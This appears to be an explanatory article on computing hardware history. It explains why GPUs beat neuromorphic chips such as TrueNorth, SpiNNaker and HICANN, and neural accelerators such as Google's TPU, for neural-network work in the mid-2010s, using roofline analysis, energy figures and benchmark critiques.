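# Why GPUs Beat Neuromorphic and Custom Neural-Network Chips in the Mid-2010s

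## Graphics processors, neuromorphic chips and neural accelerators

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a programmable chip with hundreds or thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Manufacturers first sold GPUs for drawing images on a screen. Between about 2012 and 2017, researchers and companies used them to train almost all neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation. Chips made specifically for neural networks had existed since the 1980s, and several groups finished new ones in these years, promising far lower energy use. Most of these specialised chips were little used outside research. The main exception was a chip that Google built for its own data centres, which only ran networks that GPUs or other machines had already trained.

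### The arithmetic of a neural network

A neural network consists of artificial neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (an adjustable number that sets how strongly that input counts), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Schuman, Potok and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Neuromorphic Computing and Neural Networks in Hardware*, write the output of neuron *j* as

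$$y_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{i,j}\,x_i\right)$$

where the *x* are the inputs, the *w* are the weights and *f* is the function at the end, called the activation function.

Sato and Young (2017), two Google employees, explain in *An in-depth look at Google’s first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* that three inputs and two neurons need six multiplications, whose results are added in two groups of three. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the first neuron has weights 2, 0 and 1, its sum is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. If the second has weights −1, 1 and −1, its sum is −1 + 2 − 3 = −2. The six weights can be arranged in rows and columns as a matrix, so these multiplications and sums are a matrix multiplication. A common activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, which makes the outputs 5 and 0. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs and repeats the process with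 its own weights. The six networks that Google surveyed in its own services in July 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights each.

Training finds the weights. If the first neuron should have given 4, its output of 5 is too high by 1. A standard rule lowers each weight in proportion to the error and to the weight's input. With a small step size of 0.05, the weights 2, 0 and 1 become 1.95, −0.10 and 0.85, and the output falls to 1.95 − 0.20 + 2.55 = 4.30, which is closer to 4. Training repeats this correction for every weight over a great many examples, often for days.

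Inference means running the finished network on new inputs, with the weights fixed. It uses the same multiplications and additions as training but makes different demands on a chip, partly because it usually needs less precision. Google engineers Jouppi, Young and colleagues wrote in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that virtually all training at the time used floating-point numbers, which can represent both very small and very large values, whereas 8-bit whole numbers were usually good enough for inference. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers.

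Training and inference also differ in how quickly they must return results. Fetching weights from memory is slow, so both usually process inputs in batches, which lets each fetched weight serve several inputs. Training can use large batches because no user is waiting for an answer. A service that responds to speech from a phone must use smaller ones because it cannot hold a user's request until a few hundred others arrive. A chip can therefore be very good at training and mediocre at inference, or the reverse.

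### Kinds of chip

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) can run almost any program but does relatively few calculations at once. A GPU does many more at once and is still programmable. Nvidia's GTX 580 gaming card had 512 arithmetic cores and 3 gigabytes of memory. According to NVIDIA (2015), each of the two GPUs on its later K80 card had 2,496 cores and 12 gigabytes.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one kind of task, giving up generality in the hope of gaining speed, economy or both. A neural accelerator is an ASIC for the multiplications and additions of ordinary neural networks, with no attempt to copy biology. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) falls between an ASIC and a programmable processor, because the buyer can reconfigure its circuits after manufacture. Designers often try an idea on an FPGA before they pay for an ASIC. The makers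 of neuFlow, an early accelerator for image-processing networks, tried their design on an FPGA and also prepared a custom chip.

"Neuromorphic" is harder to define. According to Schuman and colleagues, Carver Mead coined the term in 1990 for chips whose analogue circuits mimicked biological neural systems. (Analogue circuits compute with continuously varying voltages and currents rather than zeros and ones.) The term then spread to almost any hardware for neural networks that departs from the von Neumann architecture, the usual design in which a processor fetches both program and data from a separate memory. Indiveri and Liu (2015), in *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems*, treat having memory and computation in the same place as the most striking feature of such systems. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) defines the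 term more narrowly, as hardware that mimics the structure of biological networks and their signalling by spikes, the all-or-nothing pulses that neurons send to one another.

The broad sense of "neuromorphic" is of little use for comparing chips, because it can include designs that share only an unusual memory layout. The narrower sense describes a distinct design approach, in which circuits imitate neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons). These circuits usually communicate by spikes, so a part of the chip with nothing to signal can stay nearly idle. Schuman and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 papers and found that low power was by far the most common reason researchers of the 2010s gave for building such hardware. The human brain, the usual standard of comparison, runs on about 20 watts.

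### Process nodes

Chips also differ in how small a factory can make their features. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named after a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that until the mid-1990s this length roughly matched both the length of a transistor's gate, which switches the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30 per cent, so about twice as many transistors fitted into the same area (0.7 × 0.7 is about a half).

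After that the dimensions diverged. Transistors at the 130 nm node had gates 70 nm long, while Intel's at the 22 nm node, in 2011, had gates 26 nm long. The node number is now little more than the name of a generation, though a smaller number still indicates a newer process with denser transistors.

Any comparison of chips made with different manufacturing processes mixes the effects of design with those of manufacturing. If process names gave true lengths, a 28 nm process would fit about 22 times as many transistors into a given area as a 130 nm process. The real ratio is not exactly 22, but it is large, and some of the best-known neuromorphic chips of the period used older, coarser processes.

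### Chips that fit more than one definition

The University of Manchester unveiled SpiNNaker in January 2012, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). It is widely called neuromorphic, but it has no neuron circuits. Each chip has 18 small ARM processor cores of a standard commercial design, which simulate the neurons in software. Indiveri and Liu note that it keeps much of the memory arrangement of a conventional computer and can run algorithms unrelated to neural networks. *The Impact of On-chip Communication on Memory Technologies for Neuromorphic Systems* (2018) accurately describes the chip as both a custom-designed ASIC and the most "general-purpose" approach to large neuromorphic systems. The neuromorphic part of SpiNNaker is its communication network, which carries enormous numbers of tiny packets, each representing a spike sent from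 one neuron to many others.

SpiNNaker could run any program written for it, including new kinds of network, and each package included a separate 128-megabyte memory chip alongside the processor chip. Inflexibility and reliance on on-chip memory therefore can't explain why every neuromorphic chip lost to GPUs.

Its successor, SpiNNaker2, further blurs the line between neuromorphic chips and neural accelerators. Each of its 152 cores contains an accelerator, a circuit for matrix multiplication (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026, *The SpiNNaker2 chip*). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other recent mixed designs as neuromorphic, including IBM's NorthPole, which places memory beside computation but is not strictly spiking, and the Chinese Tianjic, which runs both spiking and ordinary networks.

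Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) raises the opposite difficulty, because it is an ASIC that takes instructions. It has about a dozen, and the five main ones read inputs from the host computer, read weights from memory, multiply matrices, apply the activation function and write the results back. Sato and Young call programmability an important design goal, and Google ran several quite different types of network on the chip. "Application-specific" here therefore refers to a fairly wide family of calculations. But the first TPU treated weights as read-only, because Google had designed it for inference alone, and its matrix unit was of little use for general computing. It was also not neuromorphic in the narrower sense, since it sent no spikes and fetched its weights from a separate memory chip.

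GPUs also became more like neural accelerators. In 2017 Nvidia introduced the V100, a GPU with added units called Tensor Cores, which only multiply small matrices. The V100 is still a GPU, because programmers can use its other cores for any purpose, but much of its speed on neural networks comes from the Tensor Cores, which are in effect a neural accelerator on the same chip. The years before 2017 therefore give a cleaner comparison between programmable and special-purpose hardware, because the advantage of GPUs from the V100 onwards comes partly from fixed matrix circuits.

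### The main chips of the period

| Chip | Type | Maker | Year | Process node | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS (HICANN chip) | Neuromorphic, mixed analogue and digital | Heidelberg University | Project began 2011 | 180 nm | Faster-than-life simulation of brain models |
| SpiNNaker | Neuromorphic, software on ARM cores | University of Manchester | 2012 | 130 nm | Real-time simulation of large spiking networks |
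| Neurogrid | Neuromorphic, mixed analogue and digital | Stanford University | By 2015 | 180 nm | Real-time simulation of the brain's cortex |
| TrueNorth | Neuromorphic, digital | IBM | By 2015 | 28 nm | Low-power pattern recognition with spikes |
| K80 | GPU | Nvidia | In data centres by 2015 | 28 nm | General parallel computing, including training |
| TPU (first version) | Neural accelerator | Google | 2015 | 28 nm | Inference in Google's data centres |
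| Loihi | Neuromorphic, digital | Intel | By 2018 | 14 nm | Spiking networks that learn on the chip |

*Spiking Neural Networks Hardware Implementations and Challenges* (2020) gives the process nodes of the neuromorphic chips, and Jouppi and colleagues give those of the K80 and the TPU. The dates are less exact. SpiNNaker's is the year it was unveiled, though Indiveri and Liu say the project began in 2005. "By" before a year means that the chip was already in use or described in print that year.

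Manchester, Stanford and Heidelberg built their machines mainly to simulate brains. Of the four neuromorphic systems that came before Loihi, *Spiking Neural Networks Hardware Implementations and Challenges* identifies only TrueNorth as aimed at low-power machine learning. To a fair extent, then, GPUs beat chips that were not designed for machine learning.

### What it means to say that GPUs won

GPUs beat the other chips in adoption. People chose them to train neural networks and, with important exceptions, for much of the inference that ran on servers. GPUs did not necessarily use the least energy per operation, since a chip can be the most efficient available and still find few buyers. Indiveri and Liu, who were sympathetic to the neuromorphic approach, conceded in 2015 that it had few well-established products on the market.

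There is strong evidence that GPUs were adopted for training, much of it from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two GTX 580 GPUs for five to six days. It cut the winning error rate from 26 per cent to 16 per cent, with an error counted when the right answer was not among the program's first five guesses. Milakov's chart in *Deep Learning With GPUs* gives the share of teams using GPUs as 15, 83 and 95 per cent, apparently for 2012, 2013 and 2014. Milakov worked for Nvidia, and by 2015 the company had spent two years providing hardware to contestants who needed it, so the last two figures probably overstate what researchers would have bought with their own money, though hardly by enough to hide a rival type of chip.

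Google's purchases are better evidence of GPUs' advantage than any contest. Jouppi and colleagues report that in 2013, when Google started a project to build its own inference chip, it bought off-the-shelf GPUs for training.

The claim that GPUs won is weaker for inference. Park, Naumov and colleagues (2018) aimed most of the optimisations in *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* at CPUs, because many of Facebook's inference workloads needed the flexibility, availability and quick response that CPUs provided. Google's TPU ran the company's own networks much faster than Nvidia's K80 GPU did.

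## Why matrix arithmetic suits graphics processors

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Each multiplication breaks up into many small, independent sums, and a GPU can work on thousands of them at once. Matrix multiplication also uses each number repeatedly, which matters because even a GPU calculates much faster than it can read from memory.

### From a layer to a matrix multiplication

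The two-neuron layer described earlier gave the sums 5 and −2 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a second example has the inputs 0, 1 and 2, for which the sums are 2 and −1. If each neuron's weights form a row and each example forms a column, one multiplication handles both examples:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

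Each number on the right is the sum for one neuron and one example. A layer with *n* inputs and *m* neurons needs *m* × *n* × *B* multiplications for a batch of *B* examples. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 neurons and 128 examples, that comes to about 2.1 billion multiplications, which produce 524,288 sums. No sum depends on any other, so a chip can compute them in any order, or many at once.

Correcting the weights takes two more multiplications of the same kind. The first is the errors times the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped, which shows how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the errors. The second is the errors times the inputs, which gives a correction for every weight. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) lists these three products among the four most heavily used computations in its training program.

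Neural networks suited GPUs partly because researchers designed them to. In the networks that Coates and colleagues trained, each neuron received input from only a small patch of an image, so most entries in the weight matrix were zero. Their first GPU program ran at 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than 1 trillion. They then grouped the neurons into blocks, with every neuron in a block connected to the same patch. This let the GPU compute each block by multiplying full matrices, and the main matrix multiplications ran at 702 to 885 billion operations per second.

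### How a GPU divides the work

Nvidia's GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, has 240 cores, arranged in 30 multiprocessors of eight cores each. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) describes how the card divides work. The programmer writes instructions for a thread, a sequence of steps that handles one small piece of the data, and groups the threads into blocks. The card assigns each block to a multiprocessor. Threads in the same block share 16 kilobytes of memory that is about ten times as fast as the card's 1-gigabyte main memory, which all threads can use.

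In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) divided the work this way to train a network that reads handwritten digits. One layer of 2,500 neurons fed a layer of 2,000, and each neuron in the second layer needed a sum of 2,501 terms, one of them a constant. The program split each sum into 79 pieces of up to 32 terms and gave each piece its own thread. With 256 threads per block, the layer used 632 blocks and about 158,000 working threads. A second routine then added the 79 pieces for each neuron and applied the activation function.

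GPU programs deliberately use far more threads than there are cores, so that while one thread waits for a number from main memory, the multiprocessor can switch to another that is ready to run. The card reads memory most efficiently when neighbouring threads need neighbouring numbers, because it can combine their requests into one. This is easy to arrange for matrix multiplication, since the order in which it uses the numbers is known in advance.

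The shared memory becomes more useful when a batch turns the inputs into a matrix as well. A block of threads can copy a 32 × 32 square from each matrix into shared memory, and the two squares together take up 8 kilobytes in 32-bit numbers. Multiplying them requires 32,768 multiplications but only 2,048 numbers from main memory, so the block uses each number 32 times before moving on to the next pair of squares.

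These features come from graphics. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) points out that a graphics card can process every pixel independently, and that a delay to one pixel doesn't matter if the whole picture is ready in time. GPU designers could therefore give up speed on any single thread to fit more arithmetic units. CPU designers devote much more of the chip to finishing one task quickly, for instance by guessing which instruction will come next.

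Small layers are a poor fit for a GPU. The last layer of the digit network had only ten neurons, one for each digit, and the routine that finished its sums used only one block of threads, which occupied one of the card's 30 multiprocessors.

Moving data onto the card is also slow. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with 0.5 per cent of that time spent on the calculation and the rest on transfers. They avoided most of this delay by keeping the weights on the card throughout training and sending the examples over in large chunks. Because the weights had to fit on the card, its memory limited the size of the network. AlexNet ran on two GPUs because the 3 gigabytes of memory on one were not enough.

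### Comparing a CPU with a GPU

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare an Intel server CPU, the Xeon E5-2690v4, with Nvidia's P100 GPU. They list 28 parallel calculations for the CPU and 3,584 for the GPU. The GPU's clock is slower, at 1.1 gigahertz against the CPU's 2.6 to 3.5, but its memory delivers 732 gigabytes per second against 76.8. The CPU reaches its nearest store of data in 5 to 12 clock cycles, while the GPU takes 80.

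The 128-fold gap in parallel calculations is misleading because the GPU's 3,584 is the number of individual arithmetic units, while the CPU's 28 appears to be the number of threads. The CPU figure leaves out vector instructions, which let one thread operate on several numbers at once.

Operations per second make a fairer comparison. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the 18-core Intel Haswell CPU in Google's servers could do at most 1.3 trillion floating-point operations per second and read 51 gigabytes per second from memory. One of the two GPUs on a K80 card could do 2.8 trillion operations and read 160 gigabytes per second. The GPU therefore had about twice the arithmetic speed and three times the memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read from memory). These figures somewhat understate the K80's performance, because Google left off a mode that raises its clock speed. With that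 mode on, the two GPUs together had a peak of 8.7 trillion operations per second.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Whether a program can use all of a chip's arithmetic depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves from memory. The roofline model, which Jouppi and colleagues adapted from scientific computing, expresses the limit as

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(P,\ \beta \times I)$$

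where *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, *β* is its memory bandwidth and *I* is the arithmetic intensity. On a graph, attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the peak and then stays level, like a sloping roof that meets a flat one. On the slope, extra arithmetic units are useless because the chip cannot supply them with numbers.

Take a layer of 4,096 neurons with 4,096 inputs. It has about 16.8 million weights, which occupy 67 megabytes as 32-bit numbers of 4 bytes each. Every example in the batch uses every weight for one multiplication and one addition. If the chip reads each weight once per batch, the intensity is

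$$I = \frac{2 \times 4096^2 \times B}{4 \times 4096^2} = \frac{B}{2}\ \text{operations per byte}$$

For a single example, *I* is 0.5, so one K80 GPU can reach at most 160 billion × 0.5 = 80 billion operations per second, about 3 per cent of its peak. Reading the weights takes 0.42 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take only 0.012. Reaching full speed takes 2,800 ÷ 160 = 17.5 operations per byte, which means a batch of 35. Processing that batch takes about as long as processing one example. The calculation leaves out the inputs and outputs, but at a batch of 35 they add less than 2 per cent to the memory traffic.

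Jouppi and colleagues place the K80's turning point at 9 operations per byte. They apparently count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the figure.

Image networks reach high arithmetic intensity with much smaller batches because most of their layers are convolutional, applying the same few weights at every position in the image. One convolutional network at Google did 2,888 operations per byte of weights with a batch of 8, or 361 per example. An ordinary network in the same survey did 200 with a batch of 200, or one per example. Most of AlexNet's arithmetic was in its first five layers, which were convolutional, so it was well suited to a GPU even before batching.

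### Why batches favour training

In *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*, Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao measured how batching affected the speed of a speech-recognition network on an Nvidia C2070. Processing one second of speech took 490 milliseconds with a batch of 1, 250 with 2, 125 with 4 and 66 with 8. Each doubling of the batch roughly halved the time, as the sloping part of the roofline predicts. A batch of 128 took 20 milliseconds, only about three times faster than a batch of 8, presumably because the GPU was near the flat part of the roofline.

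Researchers choose the batch size for training, though a very large batch means fewer weight updates for the same number of examples. Raina and colleagues used batches of 192 examples, AlexNet's designers used 128, and Coates and colleagues used 96. All three are well above the 35 that the example layer needs on a K80.

A service that answers users has less choice of batch size. If 1,000 requests arrive each second, collecting 35 of them takes about 35 milliseconds. The developers of one Google application required 99 per cent of answers within 7 milliseconds. With a batch of 16, the K80 met this limit and handled 13,461 requests per second. A batch of 64 raised the rate to 36,465 but also raised the response time to 8.3 milliseconds. The time limit therefore held the GPU to 37 per cent of the higher rate.

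The same measurements show that real programs can fall far below the roofline. The application's network had 20 million weights, so 13,461 requests per second amount to about 0.54 trillion operations per second, while the roofline allows 1.28 trillion at a batch of 16. Part of the difference came from the host computer, whose time Jouppi and colleagues included.

### Four experiments

Four projects between 2009 and 2012–13 persuaded many researchers that GPUs were worth the trouble of programming.

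| Experiment | GPUs | Network size | Time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | One GTX 280 | 45 million weights | 29 minutes per million examples | 72.6 times faster than a dual-core CPU |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | One GTX 280 | 12.1 million weights | 114.5 hours | About 40 times faster than a CPU |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Two GTX 580s | About 60 million weights | Five to six days | No CPU timing |
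| Coates and colleagues, 2013 | 12 GTX 680s | Over 1 billion weights | A couple of days | Similar scale to a Google system of 1,000 machines |

Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, an early type of neural network that learns one layer at a time from unlabelled examples. They timed four layer sizes on a GPU and a CPU. The GPU was 12.9 times as fast as the CPU on the smallest layer, which had 0.6 million weights, and 16.2 times as fast on the next, which had 4.2 million. On the two largest, with 37 and 45 million weights, it was 68.0 and 72.6 times as fast.

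The paper's timings suggest that the ratios rose mainly because the CPU became less efficient, although the paper attributes the rise to large matrices, which give the GPU more blocks to work on. Between the layer with 4.2 million weights and the one with 45 million, the number of weights grew 10.75-fold. The GPU's time grew 9.4-fold, so the GPU became only slightly more efficient, while the CPU's time grew 42-fold. If the CPU's time per weight had stayed the same, the GPU would have been about 19 times as fast as the CPU on the largest layer.

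Matrix size did matter elsewhere in the study. The GPU's advantage fell to about tenfold when each group of neurons received input from only one patch of an image, because the work then consisted of many small multiplications.

Cireşan and colleagues used an old training method on a plain network without convolution, and their contribution was scale. They slightly distorted the 60,000 training images in a new way on every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The best network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35 per cent, compared with 0.39 per cent for the best earlier result. They concluded that hardware progress might matter more than progress in algorithms.

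They also trained on one image at a time, which is the worst case for a GPU under the roofline model. The GPU was still faster than the CPU because, with a batch of 1, the speed of both depends on memory bandwidth. The main forward routine on the GPU read 115 gigabytes per second, far more than a desktop CPU of the time could manage.

AlexNet's result in the ImageNet contest made the strongest impression, but the network provides the least evidence of how GPUs compare with other chips. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built it, published no CPU timing. Thompson and Spanuth repeat Nvidia's figure that a GPU runs AlexNet more than 35 times as fast as a CPU, but Nvidia sells GPUs, and the figure is for later hardware and software.

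Coates and colleagues set out to match a Google system that used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. They trained networks of more than 1 billion weights on three servers, each with four GPUs, and, like Google, found neurons that responded to faces. All 16 of their servers, with 64 GPUs in total, could train a network of 11.2 billion weights in about three days. This larger network was no better than one with 1.8 billion weights, and its best face-detecting neuron was slightly less accurate (86.5 against 88.2 per cent).

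The Register (2013), citing *Wired*, reported that Google's equipment cost about $1 million and the GPU system about $20,000. The $20,000 can hardly cover all 16 servers, because their 64 GTX 680 cards alone would have cost about $32,000 at the launch price of $499. The figure is plausible for the three servers that matched Google's result.

The saving also depended on the network connecting the servers, InfiniBand, which is much faster than ordinary Ethernet. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying 250 million weights between machines over Ethernet would take at least 8 seconds, whereas a GPU could compute the corrections from one image in milliseconds. On a slow network, the same GPUs would have been idle most of the time.

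### How much of the speedup came from slow CPU code

A speedup is a ratio, and a badly written CPU program raises it as surely as a good GPU program does. Vanhoucke and colleagues, who worked at Google, show how large this effect can be. They improved a CPU program for their speech network in stages, on what appears to have been one core of a four-core Xeon. The GPU program took 490 milliseconds with a batch of 1 and 20 with a batch of 128, which gives these ratios:

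| CPU program | Time for one second of speech | GPU advantage, batch of 1 | GPU advantage, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain floating-point | 3.89 s | 7.9× | 195× |
| Hand-tuned | 3.09 s | 6.3× | 155× |
| With vector instructions | 1.36 s | 2.8× | 68× |
| Vector instructions and 8-bit numbers | 0.47 s | 0.96× | 24× |

The same GPU could appear slightly slower than a CPU or 195 times as fast, depending on the CPU program and the batch. Using the CPU's other three cores would have reduced the ratios further. The last row applies mainly to inference, because training then needed more than 8 bits of precision.

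Lee and colleagues at Intel tested 14 common types of calculation, including matrix multiplication, sorting and database search, for which other researchers had reported GPU speedups of 10 to 1,000 times. After tuning the programs for both chips, they found that a GTX 280 GPU was on average only 2.5 times as fast as Intel's four-core Core i7-960.

Intel had an obvious interest in this result. The blogger mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that Intel had compared a two-year-old GPU with a recent CPU. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs*, an Nvidia spokesman complained that it was unclear which programs Intel had run, and said that multi-core CPUs were not easy to program well either.

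The blogger's objection is fair about the GPUs then on sale. It applies less to the early neural-network results, because Raina and colleagues and Cireşan and colleagues both used the GTX 280. But Intel's average includes tasks such as sorting, which suit a GPU much less than matrix multiplication does, so 2.5 is probably too low for training neural networks.

The study by Raina and colleagues is the more convincing of the two with CPU timings, because they tried two highly tuned CPU libraries for matrix arithmetic and reported the faster result. Poorly optimized CPU code therefore explains little of their ratios of 13 and 16 for the smaller layers, though a CPU with four cores would have narrowed the gap.

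The fortyfold speedup that Cireşan and colleagues reported is more doubtful. They do not describe how they tuned the CPU program, and they mention vector instructions only as something that might speed it up, by at most four times. Training on one image reads each weight three times and writes it once, moving 16 bytes per weight. Their GPU updated up to 5 billion weights per second, so it moved roughly 80 gigabytes per second. A CPU program 40 times slower would have moved only 2 gigabytes per second, but the memory bus of their Core 2 Quad had a nominal capacity of about 10.7 gigabytes per second. A better CPU program might therefore have cut the speedup to about ten.

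A mid-2010s GPU probably trained large networks about ten to twenty times as fast as a desktop CPU, though its lead over the best server CPUs was smaller. A single card that fitted into an ordinary computer could therefore cut months of training to a week or two.

None of these experiments included a neuromorphic chip or a neural accelerator. Matrix multiplication suits any chip with enough multipliers and memory bandwidth, so its fit with GPUs explains why researchers moved away from CPUs, but not why they would prefer a GPU to a chip designed for the same arithmetic. Under the roofline model, a chip could even beat the GPU by keeping its weights next to its multipliers. It would not have to fetch them from a separate memory, so it could run at full speed on a single example.

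## Storing every weight on the chip

A GPU keeps its weights in separate memory chips on the same card and fetches them as it needs them. Two of the best-known neuromorphic chips of the period, Heidelberg University's HICANN and IBM's TrueNorth, instead give each connection in the network its own circuit, a hardware synapse, close to the neuron it feeds. This saves time and energy because no weights have to be moved while the network runs, but the number of synapses on the chip puts a hard limit on the size of the network.

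### HICANN's analogue synapses

HICANN is the chip from which the BrainScaleS machine is built. Each chip has 512 neuron circuits and 114,688 synapses, according to *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026). The synapses fill two grids of 224 by 256, as Schemmel, Brüderle and colleagues describe in *A Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware System for Large-Scale Neural Modeling*. Each synapse measures 15 by 10 micrometres. It contains four bits of memory for its weight, which allow 16 strengths, and a decoder that picks out the spikes meant for it.

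A spike crosses the chip as a six-bit number that identifies its sender. When the number matches a synapse's address, the synapse releases a short pulse of current proportional to its weight. The synapses feeding one neuron circuit share a pair of wires, and currents flowing into the same wire add up, so the chip needs no arithmetic unit for the sum. The neuron circuit collects the charge, and once its voltage passes a threshold, it sends out a spike and resets. The circuits' capacitors are small, so this happens about 10,000 times as fast as in a brain.

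Users have some choice in how they use the synapses. Schmidt, Montes and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Clean Room to Machine Room* that up to 64 neuron circuits can be joined into one neuron with as many as 14,080 inputs, but a chip configured this way has only eight neurons. Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues (2014) describe in *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* how neighbouring synapses can be paired to get 8-bit weights, which halves the number of synapses available.

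To build larger networks, the Heidelberg group leaves the silicon wafer uncut and adds wiring between its 384 chips. One wafer has about 43 million usable synapses, and the full machine has 20 wafers.

### TrueNorth's grid of switches

TrueNorth is a digital chip. Merolla, Arthur and Alvarez-Icaza report that it has 5.4 billion transistors, about as many as a large GPU of the time. The transistors form 4,096 cores, each with 256 input lines and 256 neurons. In each core, the lines and neurons cross in a grid with a synapse at every crossing, which makes 65,536 synapses per core and 268 million on the chip.

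Each synapse stores a single bit, on or off. *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (Esser, Merolla and colleagues, 2016) explains how a small table sets the synapse's strength. Every input line has one of four types, and every neuron has a table that gives each type a strength between −255 and 255. Suppose a neuron's table gives 3 for type 1 and −2 for type 2, and its threshold is 4. If spikes arrive on two type 1 lines and one type 2 line, and the neuron's synapses on all three lines are on, its internal state rises by 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, so it fires and resets. If one of the type 1 synapses were off, the state would rise by only 1. The chip normally updates its neurons 1,000 times a second.

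A TrueNorth neuron can send its spikes to only one input line on one core, from which they reach up to 256 neurons. *Spiking Optical Flow for Event-based Sensors Using IBM's TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System* (2017) reports that this cuts communication 256-fold compared with sending a separate message to each neuron. But a neuron whose output has to reach two cores needs a duplicate, which uses up another neuron and its synapses.

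TrueNorth's one-bit synapses are very compact. Each core has 12.75 kilobytes of memory, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), and the synapses use 8 of them. That comes to about 53 megabytes of memory for the whole chip. SRAM, the usual on-chip memory, needs six transistors per bit, so memory probably accounts for nearly half of the chip's transistors.

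A GPU has no circuits dedicated to particular connections. AlexNet computes about 724 million connections for each image, so each of the 2,496 cores in one K80 GPU works through about 290,000 of them in turn. The 12 gigabytes of memory beside that GPU can hold 3 billion 32-bit weights.

### The energy cost of fetching a weight

*Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Song Han, Jeff Pool and colleagues, 2015) lists the energy that basic operations use on a 45 nm chip. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and adding two takes 0.9. Reading a 32-bit number from a small on-chip memory takes 5 picojoules. Reading it from DRAM, which is on separate chips, takes 640 picojoules, about 140 times as much as the multiplication and addition together.

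On these figures, reading AlexNet's 61 million weights once from DRAM takes 39 millijoules, while all the arithmetic for one image takes 3.3. A chip that stored the weights on board would avoid most of the energy used to read them. A GPU can also avoid most of it by processing images in batches, since reading the weights once for 128 images takes 0.3 millijoules per image. The calculation leaves out the energy used to move each layer's outputs and to handle instructions on a GPU. Even so, the energy case for on-chip storage is much stronger for a device that handles one input at a time than for training.

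Measurements of whole chips show a smaller gap than the energy used to read DRAM suggests. Modha (2014), in *Supercomputing 2014*, reports that TrueNorth does 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or 22 picojoules per operation. Nvidia rated the K80 card at 300 watts, which at peak speed is about 69 picojoules per multiply-add. TrueNorth was about three times as efficient per operation, although its synapses were simple switches and the GPU was handling 32-bit numbers. TrueNorth also skips connections whose input is silent, whereas a GPU usually still multiplies by zero, so TrueNorth's advantage on a whole task could be larger.

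HICANN shows that keeping the weights in place does not guarantee low energy use. In *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017) estimate 3.6 and 10 nanojoules per synaptic event for two brain models on a BrainScaleS wafer. The lower figure is more than five times the energy of a DRAM read. Both estimates are based on the wafer module's maximum power of 2 kilowatts, because the system could not reduce its power when it had less to do. The figure would be 0.1 nanojoules if every synapse were busy, but both models used less than a tenth of the wafer's synapses.

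### Cannell's argument for external memory

Jacob Cannell argued against on-chip synapses in a 2015 discussion on LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum. He was writing software to run neural networks faster on GPUs, so he knew the subject well but had a stake in the GPU side.

He estimates that a transistor costs about ten times as much in a logic chip as in a memory chip, so he argues that it makes sense to have about ten times as many bits of memory as transistors of logic. A GPU can reach that ratio because it swaps parts of the network in and out of cheap external memory. A chip that stores every synapse on board keeps all its data in the more expensive silicon. A large network then needs many such chips, which have to exchange more data with one another.

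Cannell added that fixed synapses make a chip less flexible. On a GPU, many connections can share one stored weight and software can compress the weights, neither of which is possible on a chip with one circuit per connection. He accepted that neuromorphic chips saved energy, but he thought HICANN, TrueNorth and a GPU could each update about a trillion synapses per second for a similar area of silicon. At equal speed, the GPU's larger and more flexible memory made it the better choice for the time being.

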